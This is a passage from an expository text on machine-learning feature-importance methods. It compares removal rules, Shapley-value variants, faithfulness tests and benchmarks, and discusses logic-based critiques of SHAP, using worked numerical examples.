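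People tend to take a score of zero to mean that the feature is irrelevant. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant". The table applies their main definitions to X2 in the model that outputs X1.

| Kind of irrelevance | Definition | Is X2 irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing only this feature never changes the model's output | Yes |
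| Marginal | The feature by itself carries no information about the outcome | No |
| Conditional | The feature adds no information once we know the others | Yes |
| Risk-based | The best model of a given type is just as accurate without it | Yes |
| Causal | Changing the feature in the world would not change the outcome | The data can't tell us |

The last answer depends on why X1 and X2 agree. If X2 influences X1, changing X2 would change the outcome.

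For each method, Raskutti and colleagues then ask which kind of irrelevance it is meant to detect and whether it gives a score of zero to exactly the features that are irrelevant in that sense. Leave-one-covariate-out does this by definition for risk-based irrelevance, provided we compare the best models with and without the feature. Shapley values of prediction error do not, since they give X2 a score of 0.08 even though it is irrelevant in this sense.

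Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that with conditional removal, an optimal model and cross-entropy loss, a Shapley value of zero means that the feature adds no information about the outcome to any coalition. Under those conditions no marginal contribution is negative, so the average is zero only if every contribution is zero. A zero Shapley value is therefore stronger evidence of irrelevance than a zero from leave-one-covariate-out. In practice, though, many features the model could do without have nonzero Shapley values.

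For scores that explain single predictions, the weakness is instead that a feature can score zero despite having an effect. This can happen with both Integrated Gradients and causal Shapley values when a feature's positive and negative effects cancel. Raskutti and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives zero to any feature that has no effect along its path, and that causal Shapley values give zero to any feature whose intervention has no effect in any coalition. A feature that has no effect when set alone can still get a nonzero causal Shapley value. In the earlier model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, each input scores ¼ when the output is 1, although setting either one alone leaves the average output at ½.

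Even when retraining without a feature gives it a score of zero, that score depends on the type of model and the measure of error. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, X2 is the square of X1, and the outcome equals X2. X2 adds no information once X1 is known, so dropping it doesn't raise the error of a flexible model, which can learn to square X1. Dropping it raises a linear model's squared error from 0 to about 0.09, because a linear model can't compute the square. A bank that will only deploy linear models should therefore keep X2, although a researcher would call it redundant.

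The choice of loss can also hide information. Squared error is lowest when a model predicts the average outcome, so a feature that affects only the spread of outcomes scores zero. A measurement that identifies patients whose recovery time is hard to predict could score zero even if it is useful to a hospital. Cross-entropy and other losses that measure how well a model predicts the whole distribution of outcomes can detect such a feature if the model is flexible enough.

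A good predictive model isn't enough to answer a causal question. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. If the dataset includes blood pressure after treatment, knowing who took the drug adds no further information, so leave-one-covariate-out gives the drug a score of zero even though it works. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if a feature was assigned at random and has no association at all with the outcome, it has no causal effect on the outcome. In this example, checking for an association means comparing strokes among treated and untreated patients in a randomized trial, without conditioning on blood pressure.

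They also tested the definitions on ten kinds of simulated data, each with six structured features and twelve columns of noise. When features formed causal chains, SAGE gave more importance than any other method to features that later links made redundant. When the data contained pairs of near-identical features, leave-one-covariate-out scored the useful features about as low as the noise, because either feature in a pair could replace the other. MinShap, which scores a feature by its smallest contribution to any coalition, handled the chains well but gave every feature zero when features helped only in combination. These failures match the definitions, so each method would have misled users who wanted to detect a different kind of irrelevance.

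The same distinctions apply when a protected attribute, such as sex, is supposed to be irrelevant to a model's predictions. Demographic parity requires that the predictions have no association with sex. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a person's sex, along with everything it causes, would not change the distribution of predictions. Raskutti and colleagues treat these as different definitions of irrelevance, so an auditor has to choose one before deciding whether a zero attribution means the model passes.

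### What the published guides advise

Ewald and colleagues wrote their guide for scientists who use a model to learn about the world. They start with three questions, each of which needs a different score, and illustrate them with a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may ask whether a biomarker is associated with the disease at all, whether it is needed for the best possible prediction when all the others are available, or whether a particular group of other biomarkers could replace it.

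Ewald and colleagues favour simple approaches, such as training a model on a single biomarker, for finding out whether that biomarker is associated with the disease. They say a direct statistical test of association may be enough, and that some of the more elaborate importance methods are needlessly complicated and computationally demanding for this purpose. Burk and colleagues say that scores from single-feature models are rarely useful in practice, because better tools exist for measuring the association between two variables.

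Ewald and colleagues suggest using leave-one-covariate-out or conditional permutation to find out whether a biomarker is needed. Conditional permutation shuffles a feature only among cases that have similar values for the remaining features. They suggest testing whether a particular group of other features could replace the biomarker by comparing a model trained on the group with one trained on the group plus the biomarker. They also recommend computing all scores on data the model has not seen, because even random noise can look important on training data.

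The guide by Ewald and colleagues applies this advice to a model of daily bicycle rentals, a random forest trained on 731 days of data with 12 features. The permutation test and leave-one-covariate-out ranked the features differently. Ewald and colleagues conclude from the leave-one-covariate-out scores that at least six features, including season and temperature, carry information about rentals that the others lack. Their theorem supports this conclusion only if the forests trained with and without each feature are optimal. The forest explained 90 percent of the variation in rentals, which is good but doesn't establish that the forests are optimal.

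*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, is in effect a rival guide. It recommends first defining the quantity of interest in the population, then choosing a way to estimate it, and finally obtaining statistical guarantees. On this view, the removal rule is often just a means of estimation. In the two-feature population, for example, retraining without X1 raises the loss by 0.09. Conditional permutation replaces X1 with a value drawn from cases that have the same X2. The new value is wrong 18 percent of the time, so the loss rises by 0.18, exactly twice as much. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this factor of two holds in general for squared error when the models are optimal.

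They also object to Covert and colleagues' distinction between explaining a model's error and explaining its output. In this example, removing X1 conditionally produces a mean squared change of 0.09 in the model's output, equal to the rise in error. But the two can differ when the model is wrong, as they did for the lending model that used star signs. The objection is therefore reasonable for scientists with an accurate model, but an auditor still needs the distinction.

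The two guides differ most clearly on the permutation test. Ewald and colleagues link it to the question of whether a feature is associated with the outcome by itself. Reyero Lobo and colleagues say that its score is zero exactly when a feature adds nothing beyond the others, provided the model is optimal and no feature is an exact function of the rest. The result for X2 supports Reyero Lobo and colleagues, because its score is 0 even though it predicts the outcome fairly well alone.

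The simulation by Ewald and colleagues gives each side some support. The outcome depended on X4, X5 and their product, plus a little noise. X3 was nearly identical to X4, and X1 and X2 were nearly identical to each other but unrelated to the outcome. The permutation test did not detect X3's association with the outcome, which fits the account by Reyero Lobo and colleagues. But in a linear model with interactions, it also gave importance to X1 and X2. The fitted model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which is close to zero in real cases but becomes large when either column is shuffled. That model explained 99.7 percent of the variation in the outcome, so even a very accurate model can differ from the ideal one in ways that affect this test. A scientist should ignore such terms, though an auditor would want to know about them.

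The simulation also shows how easily people can mistake a small score for zero. Ewald and colleagues state that only X5 adds information once we know the other features. Under their formula, X4 also adds some, because X3 is only a noisy copy of X4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, which fits their reported error, X4 adds about 1 percent as much as X5, which would look like zero on a bar chart.

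Despite their disagreements, none of these guides recommends Shapley values for deciding whether a feature is needed. They also deal mainly with scientific questions about whole datasets, so they would be little help to a refused applicant.

### Seven questions and the choices they call for

The table below applies the procedure to questions that a bank, its customers or a researcher might ask. It assumes that they have already agreed on what counts as one feature.

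To check whether a model uses a column, we should measure changes in the model's output rather than its error. We should compare the outputs for each shuffled case separately, so that increases and decreases can't cancel out. Conditional removal would be a poor choice here because it can assign importance to columns the model doesn't use.

For a proxy, conditional removal is the right choice for the same reason. Suppose X2 recorded applicants' sex and the bank had left it out of the model. The model's average output would be 0.9 for one sex and 0.1 for the other, and including X2 alone would give it a score of 0.16. That score would show that the predictions differ between the groups, but not which column is responsible. To find that column, Raskutti and colleagues suggest treating sex as the outcome and measuring what each column adds to the others. Two columns that reveal the same information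 about sex will both score zero on this test unless we treat them as one feature.

| Question | Removal rule | Model behaviour | Summary rule | What zero would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model read this column? | Marginal, by shuffling | Distance from the model's own output, over the dataset | Remove one feature | The output stayed the same in every shuffled case |
| Does the model act on a proxy for sex? | Conditional, with sex as an extra feature | Distance from the model's own output, over the dataset | Include one feature | Men and women get the same average output |
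| What would it cost to stop collecting this column? | Retraining | Error over the dataset | Remove one feature | A new model without it is just as accurate |
| Is this measurement associated with the outcome at all? | Retraining | Error over the dataset | Include one feature | The measurement alone does not improve the predictions |
| What made this prediction higher than usual? | Marginal | One prediction | Shapley value | The feature had no effect, or its effects cancelled |
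| Why is this applicant's risk higher than that applicant's? | Baseline, using the other applicant's values | One prediction | Shapley value | The two applicants share this value, the model ignores it, or its effects cancelled |
| How should overlapping measurements share the credit for accuracy? | Conditional | Error over the dataset | Shapley value | The measurement does not help any coalition, if the model is optimal |

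## Do the choices change the result, and can a test show which is best?

Matching a method to a question matters only if the choices change the scores on real data. Covert and colleagues made the first broad comparison. They combined up to six removal rules with five summary rules on three datasets, which gave 80 methods, 68 of them new. One removal rule set a missing feature to a default value, and another drew it uniformly from its whole range. The others were QII's rule, marginal removal, a surrogate model and, on one dataset only, a separate model for every subset of features.

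### Thirty explanations of the same predictions

The first dataset was census records. A model built from decision trees used 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Covert and colleagues explained its predictions for 256 people with 30 methods, then measured the average distance between explanations from methods that differed in only one choice.

Most removal rules gave similar scores, but default values and uniform sampling gave different ones. The scores from QII's rule and marginal removal were almost identical. Those two rules differ only in whether the removed features keep their links with one another, so either the links in this dataset are weak or the model doesn't reflect them. The census result therefore can't show how much the rules differ when features are strongly correlated, as they were in the earlier two-feature example.

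Among the summary rules, "mean when included" gave scores furthest from those of the other rules. Part of that distance arises only because this rule adds a constant to every score.

The surrogate model's results came closest to those from training separate models, as expected if both approximate conditional removal. But it occasionally made large errors, so its explanation for any one person could be far off.

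### Which genes train the best model?

For the second comparison, Covert and colleagues used data on 510 breast cancer patients and trained a logistic regression on 100 randomly chosen genes to predict each tumour's subtype. They scored the genes with 25 methods, using the error over the dataset as the model behaviour. Most methods ranked the gene ESR1 first.

To compare the rest of each ranking, they trained new models on the top gene, the top two, and so on up to the top twenty, and averaged the errors. Shapley values with a surrogate model, which is roughly SAGE, did best overall, and the mean when included came close. Including one feature at a time did poorly, possibly because it leaves out the information genes provide in combination. Uniform sampling did poorly with every summary rule.

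This is good evidence for someone who wants a short list of predictive genes. It is weaker evidence that Shapley values are the best tool for making such a list, because all 25 competing methods also scored genes. The comparison didn't include a procedure that adds one gene at a time and checks the accuracy after each addition. Such a procedure would avoid picking two genes with the same information.

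### Insertion and deletion tests

Researchers more often test explanations of single predictions, which usually have no such goal. Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced two popular tests in 2018, together with RISE.

A deletion test removes the features one by one, highest score first, until none are left, and records the model's output after each removal. The test score is the area under the curve of output against the number of features removed. If the top-ranked features are the ones the model relies on, the output should fall early, so a small area is good. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. With a good ranking, the output should rise early, so a large area is good.

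Covert and colleagues ran both tests on explanations of 100 handwritten digits. They tracked the model's error instead of its output, which reverses the scoring, so a good explanation has a high deletion score and a low insertion score. They also varied how the test itself removed pixels. The table compares two explanations that both use Shapley values.

| How the test removes pixels | Deletion, default-value explanation | Deletion, surrogate explanation | Insertion, default-value explanation | Insertion, surrogate explanation |
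|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 10.29 | 4.44 | 0.134 | 0.347 |
| Uses the surrogate model | 0.47 | 3.15 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| Uses a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.69 | 3.73 | 0.054 | 0.015 |

A test that removes features needs a removal rule, and an explanation that uses the same rule has an advantage. For example, the default-value explanation scores best when the test sets pixels to zero, and the surrogate explanation does when the test uses the surrogate.

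For example, the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but the pixels in the gap are already zero, so an explanation that replaces removed pixels with zero gives them no credit. A test that sets pixels to zero can't detect the omission, because it also leaves those pixels unchanged.

Covert and colleagues say that the test in the third row still favours conditional methods, although none of the explanations used that row's model. A model trained with missing pixels learns to predict from whatever remains, which is also the aim of conditional removal. They also say that the test measures the information in the pixels rather than faithfulness to the original model.

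The tests also include the other two choices. They measure the error, which is what these explanations were meant to explain. They also use coalitions of every size, which Covert and colleagues think is why Shapley values did so well. Testing whether the scores add up to the change in output is a more extreme case because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, methods with the efficiency property pass trivially.

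Some differences between methods may be unrelated to the questions they answer. When the test and the explanation both set pixels to zero, the mean when included had a deletion score of 9.51 and the Banzhaf value had 5.64. The two rules rank features identically when calculated exactly, so the gap probably comes from estimating each feature's score with a limited sample.

### Eleven ways to blank out a picture

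In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem on photographs. They scored more than a dozen attribution methods for an image classifier and repeated the tests with 11 replacements for the removed pixels, including zeros, the mean, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement used.

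The problem arises even in a linear model. Suppose a model outputs 3a + b, and we want to explain its output of 8 for a = 1 and b = 5. If removal means setting an input to zero, removing b first lowers the output to 3, while removing a first lowers it only to 5. The deletion test then favours a method that ranks b first, such as occlusion. If removal instead means subtracting a random amount that averages ½, removing a first lowers the output to 6.5 on average, while removing b first lowers it only to 7.5. The test then favours a method that ranks inputs by their weights alone.

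Picard and colleagues prove a general version for zeros and for noise, but their result for noise has the wrong sign. They add noise between 0 and 1, which raises the inputs on average, so changing the inputs with the largest weights first gives the worst deletion score instead of the best. The result would hold if they subtracted the noise. In either case, the best order for changing the inputs depends on the replacement.

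Insertion rankings changed much less, but Picard and colleagues found a reason to distrust them. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images unlike the classifier's training images, as measured by distance to the nearest one in the network's internal representation. Because the test begins with a completely replaced image, a method can score well by quickly bringing the classifier back to familiar inputs.

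None of the usual replacements avoided the problem. Those that removed the most information also produced the strangest images, and the classifier often assigned a class with high confidence even when none of the original picture remained. Filling the gap with realistic content can also fail. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, software that fills in a plausible background will add snow again, so the information the classifier uses is still there.

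Picard and colleagues propose computing an image for each classifier, one that brings the activity in its second-to-last layer to zero. This image removed information with less distortion than the alternatives. But using it is still a removal rule, and an explanation that used the same image would presumably have the same kind of advantage that default values had with the digits.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, report a more stable ranking. They compared three methods on one classifier with three replacements, subtracting each method's deletion score from its insertion score. Their own method came first each time, scoring 0.43 with noise, 0.47 with zeros and 0.26 with blurring. RISE was always second and Integrated Gradients third. Their method also had the highest average score across four classifiers. But they had trained it to do well on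 insertion curves, using all three replacements, so a high score may show only that a method was optimised for the test.

### When two tests use the same removal rule

Even if the tests used the same removal rule, they could still disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe eight tests in terms of the inputs they compare, the response that counts in the explanation's favour and how they combine the results. They prove that some of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

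In their example, a lender must give two reasons for refusing a loan. Compared with an approved applicant, the refused applicant's short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the predicted log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever the other features are. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so the lender names missed payments and recent enquiries.

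We can compare that notice with one that names missed payments and high credit use:

| Reasons in the notice | Fall in log-odds if we remove both | Rise in log-odds if we add only these two |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, enquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments, high credit use | 7 | 3 |

The first test, called comprehensiveness, favours the second notice, because removing high credit use eliminates the whole joint effect. The second test, sufficiency, favours the first notice, even though both tests use the same model, applicant and replacement values.

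Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful to the model" is an incomplete requirement until someone says what the explanation claims. If the credit-use figure is a clerical error, an applicant who received the first notice would have no reason to check that figure, although correcting it would help more than correcting either reason in the notice. This supports the first test for this purpose but not for every purpose, since removing features one at a time fails when either of two problems is enough for a refusal.

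### Planting the right answer

Researchers can try to avoid these disputes by building cases where they already know which features matter. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes one way to do this with images, which is to reassign the labels at random, so that the original picture no longer helps, and add a watermark whose position matches the new label. With two equally common classes, a model that is right more than half the time on new images must be using the watermark. An explanation that gives the watermark no credit has missed something the model uses.

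The random labels are essential. In an experiment from *AttributionLab* (2023), each image contained two objects, one in the centre and one at the edge, and either was enough to identify the class. The trained model classified every image correctly, even with only the edge objects, but did no better than guessing with only the central ones. An explanation that ignored the central objects would have described the model correctly but been marked wrong against the planted answer.

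*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this mismatch by using hand-built models whose calculations are known exactly. But knowing the calculation doesn't always supply a correct set of scores. The software lists a ground truth for simple AND and OR models but none for logical formulas in general. The card company's fraud model was such a formula, and six summary rules gave different answers even though we knew exactly how it worked.

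When a benchmark does supply exact scores, they depend on the definition its designer chose. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, created three tasks with 20 features, most of them irrelevant. In the linear task, a feature's true score is the size of its weight times its distance from the average, as a share of the total. Marginal removal gives the same formula. In the other two tasks, the true score uses the feature's value times the slope of the function that generated the data. For x² at x = 1, that gives 2, while setting x to zero changes the output by 1. These two tasks therefore measure agreement with a gradient-based score, which removal methods are not designed to compute.

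Katakam's own method, which also multiplies slopes by distances from the average, matched the planted rankings best on all three tasks. On the interaction task, its rank correlation with them was 0.53, against 0.47 for SHAP. Sharing a formula didn't guarantee success, since plain gradient times input came last on the linear task. The planted scores describe the rule behind the data, but the network may have learned something different. It fitted all the training labels even though some were random noise, so it may have used irrelevant features to memorise the noisy ones. An explanation that correctly reported this would match the planted rankings less well.

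Katakam also ran a test on census income data, where there is no planted answer. The test replaces the top-ranked features with their averages, retrains the model and measures how fast accuracy falls. The method that had done best on the planted tasks came last, although all five methods were within about 1.7 percent of one another.

### Known edits inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied these ideas to features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret. Theirs split the activity of one layer into 32,768 features. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used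 SHAP to explain the probes.

To check the scores, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised one feature at a time inside the language model and measured how far this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For a neural-network probe with 116 features, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed moderately to strongly on which features mattered, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28, and its correlation with their direction was −0.16, which is not distinguishable from zero. They conclude that agreement between methods should not replace testing by intervention.

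That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations are weak evidence against SHAP because the scores explained a probe, while the interventions tested the language model. A probe may rely on a feature that reflects sentiment but has little influence on the model's next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because they wanted to know about the language model.

Averaging the scores caused another problem. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average in the explained sentences and its average in the background sample. Both sets of sentences came from random splits of the same collection, so the difference and the sign of the score are mostly chance. As this would suggest, the average scores failed to predict direction. Scores for individual sentences did better, but their correlation with direction was still only 0.14 among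 active features.

Xie and Al-Moubayed then used 100 pairs of sentences with known edits to test whether the scores could pick out the internal features whose activity had changed. In some pairs they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, and in others they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence. They measured the chance that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for added clauses and 0.520 for deleted words. Scores averaged over many sentences also reached 0.792 for added clauses, so explaining each sentence individually gave no advantage there.

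Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that the failure occurs because a deletion spreads small changes over many features, but the baseline may also explain it. After a deletion, a feature that has just switched off has the same value as one that was never on, and SHAP compares both with the background average. Using the original sentence as the baseline would distinguish the two. Xie and Al-Moubayed rejected this option because the scores would then follow the changes in activity almost by definition. But it is the natural baseline for finding out what the edit changed. A method that answers the same question as the test passes so easily that the result isn't evidence of its quality, while a method that answers a different question can fail even if its scores are correct.

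### What the tests can settle

None of these tests can rank attribution methods unless we first specify which question the methods should answer. This supports the pluralist reply. But if a method can score well because it makes the same choices as the test, the reply's defenders can't cite the digit results as proof that Shapley values are best in general. Critics also can't cite a poor score on a test that makes different choices as proof against Shapley values.

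Tests can still expose mistakes once the question is fixed. If a model provably relies on a watermark, a method meant to find the inputs it uses should give the watermark credit. If two methods estimate the same quantity, we can check which is more accurate on problems small enough to calculate exactly. Tests that use different removal rules also sometimes agree. With Shapley values, uniform sampling did worse than marginal removal on all six digit scores. Someone could build a seventh test that favours uniform sampling, but they would need to explain why it matters what a digit classifier does with random pixels.

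Covert and colleagues advise users to rely on the tests most relevant to their intended use. A stated task, such as choosing twenty genes, gives the clearest result because success doesn't depend on anyone's definition of a correct attribution. Once we can measure success, we can search for whatever ranking does best, as Kwon and Zou did when they chose weights to minimise their prediction gap. The exact question that a Shapley value answers then no longer matters to the user. It matters most to someone who wants to divide credit for its own sake, who has no outcome against which to test the division.

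## Do the counterexamples refute Shapley values or show a different question?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that Shapley values give provably misleading information about which features matter for a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva, who work on logic-based explanation, used small models rather than benchmarks. In these models, every output can be listed and every score computed exactly.

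Their standard comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if dropping any member makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. For the card payment flagged earlier, the minimal sufficient sets were amount with place and amount with time, so all three features were relevant.

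### A warning light

One function in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) could describe a warning light that comes on (output 1) if a machine is running and exactly one of its three sensors reads 0. The machine is now running, all three sensors read 1, and the light is off (output 0).

The three readings guarantee that the light is off, whether or not the machine is running. If we leave any sensor free, it could read 0 and turn the light on. So the three sensors are the only minimal sufficient set, and the fact that the machine is running is irrelevant.

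Huang and Marques-Silva compute the Shapley values using conditional removal, treating every input as equally likely. The table gives the average output for each number of sensors kept.

| Sensors kept | Average output, running not kept | Average output, running kept | Contribution of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

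In a random order, running is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three sensors, so its Shapley value is the plain average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, and the sensors are interchangeable, so each sensor gets −23/192, or about −0.12, and running has the largest score even though it is irrelevant.

The gap grows with the size of the model. With ten sensors and the same rule, running gets a score of 0.090 and each sensor about −0.010. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up.

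The features are independent, so marginal and conditional removal give the same scores, and the dispute over removal rules can't explain this result. The model's output also depends on whether the machine is running, since that determines whether the light comes on when one sensor reads 0. The dummy property therefore doesn't require that feature to have a score of zero.

Pluralists reply that the two results are correct answers to different questions. Suppose a technician can't see the light and learns the four facts in random order. At first the chance that the light is on is 3/16. Learning that the machine is running doubles the chance, unless the technician already knows all three readings. The score of 0.17 is the average of these changes. For someone who wants to know which facts guarantee that the light is off, the answer is the three sensor readings.

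### A relevant feature that scores zero

Conversely, a feature can guarantee the prediction by itself and still have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose a model predicts a repair bill of $100 for any customer with a fixed-price contract. Without the contract, it predicts $400 or $700 for one of three types of fault, depending on the customer's location, and $0 for the other two. The numbers come from an example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, converted here into dollars. For a customer who has the contract and a fault that would be free without it, the contract alone guarantees the $100 prediction, but its Shapley value is $0. Location gets about $8 and the type of fault gets −$50.

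This is the cancellation described earlier. Learning about the contract lowers the expected bill from $142 to $100 when we know nothing else, but raises it from $50 to $100 when we already know the type of fault. These effects average to exactly zero over all orders.

If the outputs were only labels for four categories, averaging them would make no sense. We would instead measure whether the model picks this customer's category. The contract would then score ½ and the other features 0, which agrees with the logic. So for a classifier, this counterexample comes from a poor choice of model behaviour. It still holds for a model that predicts money, and the critics have also built versions with smoothly varying outputs.

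### How often this happens

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, examines all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score in 99.67 percent of the functions and outranks a relevant one in 61.72 percent. But each function has 16 inputs, and the wrong order occurs in no more than about 10 percent of all pairs of function and input. Functions like the warning light, where an irrelevant feature gets the highest score of all, make up 1.9 percent.

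Most of these functions don't resemble trained models, so published models are better evidence. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two decision trees from the literature. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs of a disease-diagnosis tree, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs of a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. In five models built from public datasets, this happened for 11.5 to 33.3 percent of the inputs they tested. The disagreement is therefore common, although the tree figures count every combination of feature values equally, even those that are rare among real patients or fruit.

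One input to the disease tree is a patient who is over five, lives in a rural area, isn't vomiting and has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). The patient's age guarantees the diagnosis when combined with either the rural address or the absence of vomiting, so petechiae are irrelevant. Their absence still scores −0.14, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.04 that the address and the absence of vomiting each score.

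In this tree, having petechiae is enough for the same diagnosis. Their absence is evidence against the diagnosis, which the tree reached by another path, and the negative score reflects this. A doctor might well want to know about such evidence, but a list of sufficient sets can't show it.

### Should irrelevant features score zero?

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that they are comparing two different measures. They answer that an irrelevant feature should have no importance under any measure, because it is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. They prove that a minimal set of changes that alters the output never includes an irrelevant feature. In the warning light example, changing any one sensor is enough to alter the output.

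This argument adds less than it seems to, because the second test has to agree with the first. By a known theorem, a feature appears in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it appears in some minimal set of changes. Relevance is still a useful idea, because the same features matter whether someone asks "why?" or "what would have to change?"

But a feature we never need to change can still affect what happens when other features change. If the machine were stopped, no sensor reading could turn the light on. An engineer who wants to know how easily the output could change has a reason to care whether the machine is running, and a score of zero would hide that feature's effect.

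How a chart is described affects what a reader can reasonably expect from it. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early promise by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. "No influence" could mean that the feature never changes the model's output, or that it made no difference to this prediction given everything else. The dummy property guarantees a zero only in the first sense, but many readers will assume the second, and the label "feature importance" gives them no reason to think otherwise.

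A technician who started with the longest bar would check whether the machine is running and learn nothing about why the light is off. So the critics are right that the chart can mislead, but they haven't shown that the number is wrong. Labelling the chart "average effect on the expected output" would be a weaker claim, and an accurate one.

### From refutation to repair

The critics' own position has moved. In 2023 they called Shapley values inadequate for explanation. A year later, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, traced the failures to the games that earlier work had used, rather than to Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, kept the formula and applied it to a new game:

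v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise

For the warning light, a coalition has value 1 only if it contains all three sensors. A sensor raises the value from 0 to 1 when it comes after the other two, which happens in a third of all orders. Each sensor therefore scores 1/3, and running scores 0.

The new game gives irrelevant features a score of zero and relevant features a positive score. If adding a feature makes a coalition sufficient, the enlarged coalition contains a minimal sufficient set that includes the feature, so the feature is relevant. A relevant feature completes at least one minimal sufficient set. Since adding a feature never lowers a coalition's value, no negative contribution can offset this one, and the feature's score is positive.

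In terms of Covert and colleagues' three choices, the repair for the warning light changes only the model behaviour. We still remove features by averaging over all inputs and summarise with Shapley values, but we measure whether the average output equals the actual output, rather than the average itself. For a yes-or-no model, the two are equal only when every input in the average gives the actual output. With more than two possible outputs, the average could match by coincidence, so we have to check each input's output individually.

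For the flagged card payment, the new game is the same as the old one, so the scores are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The critics' answer can therefore match an ordinary SHAP explanation if the baseline suits the question.

However, the new game's designers don't offer it as one option among many. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* lists properties that any game for explanation should have. A feature should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Changing the other outputs should not affect the scores, as long as those outputs still differ from the one we are explaining. The game should also work when outputs are categories rather than numbers. The 2026 paper adds that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

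Marques-Silva and colleagues also reject baseline removal, and the warning light example supports their view by their own standard. When the baseline is a stopped machine whose sensors all read 0, the running feature scores 0.25 and each sensor scores −0.08.

A defender of the pluralist reply can accept the new game but not the claim that every explanation needs it. Its scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so a loan applicant can't use them to break down a 30-point rise in predicted risk. The second property also requires that the scores not depend on how far the output would move, which is often what people want to know.

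### Choices inside the repaired game

The new game also leaves choices to the user. When a model outputs a number, the user has to decide how much it can change and still count as the same output. Suppose a model predicts 10x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, and we want to explain its output of 12 when all three are 1.

| Largest change that still counts as the same output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ |
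|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With no tolerance, changing any feature changes the output, so only the full set is sufficient and the features share the credit equally, despite the weight of 10. With a tolerance of 2, x₁ alone is sufficient. All three rows satisfy the critics' requirement that irrelevant features, and no others, score zero.

Another choice is which inputs the guarantee must cover. Checking every possible input is too slow for complex models, so the critics' tool, nuSHAP, checks only a sample, such as the training data. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the results may then differ from those for the model itself.

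The difference can be large. Suppose a model outputs X1, and X1 and X2 are equal in every row of the sample. Either feature then seems sufficient to determine the output, so each scores ½, although the model never uses X2. If we add a single row that has the same X2 as an existing row but a different X1, and so a different output, the scores change to 1 and 0. The scores therefore depend, again, on whether we count inputs that never occur.

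The critics compared the top five features chosen by nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers, so their report of essentially no correlation is too strong. The iris data have only four features, though, so even random rankings would overlap considerably. The comparison can't show which tool is better, because the two tools estimate the Shapley values of different games. Those values can disagree even when both are exact, as in the warning light example.

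### Does it make sense to add games?

Kumar and colleagues criticize the formula itself. Shapley values are unique only because of additivity, the axiom about sums of games. They quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the others.

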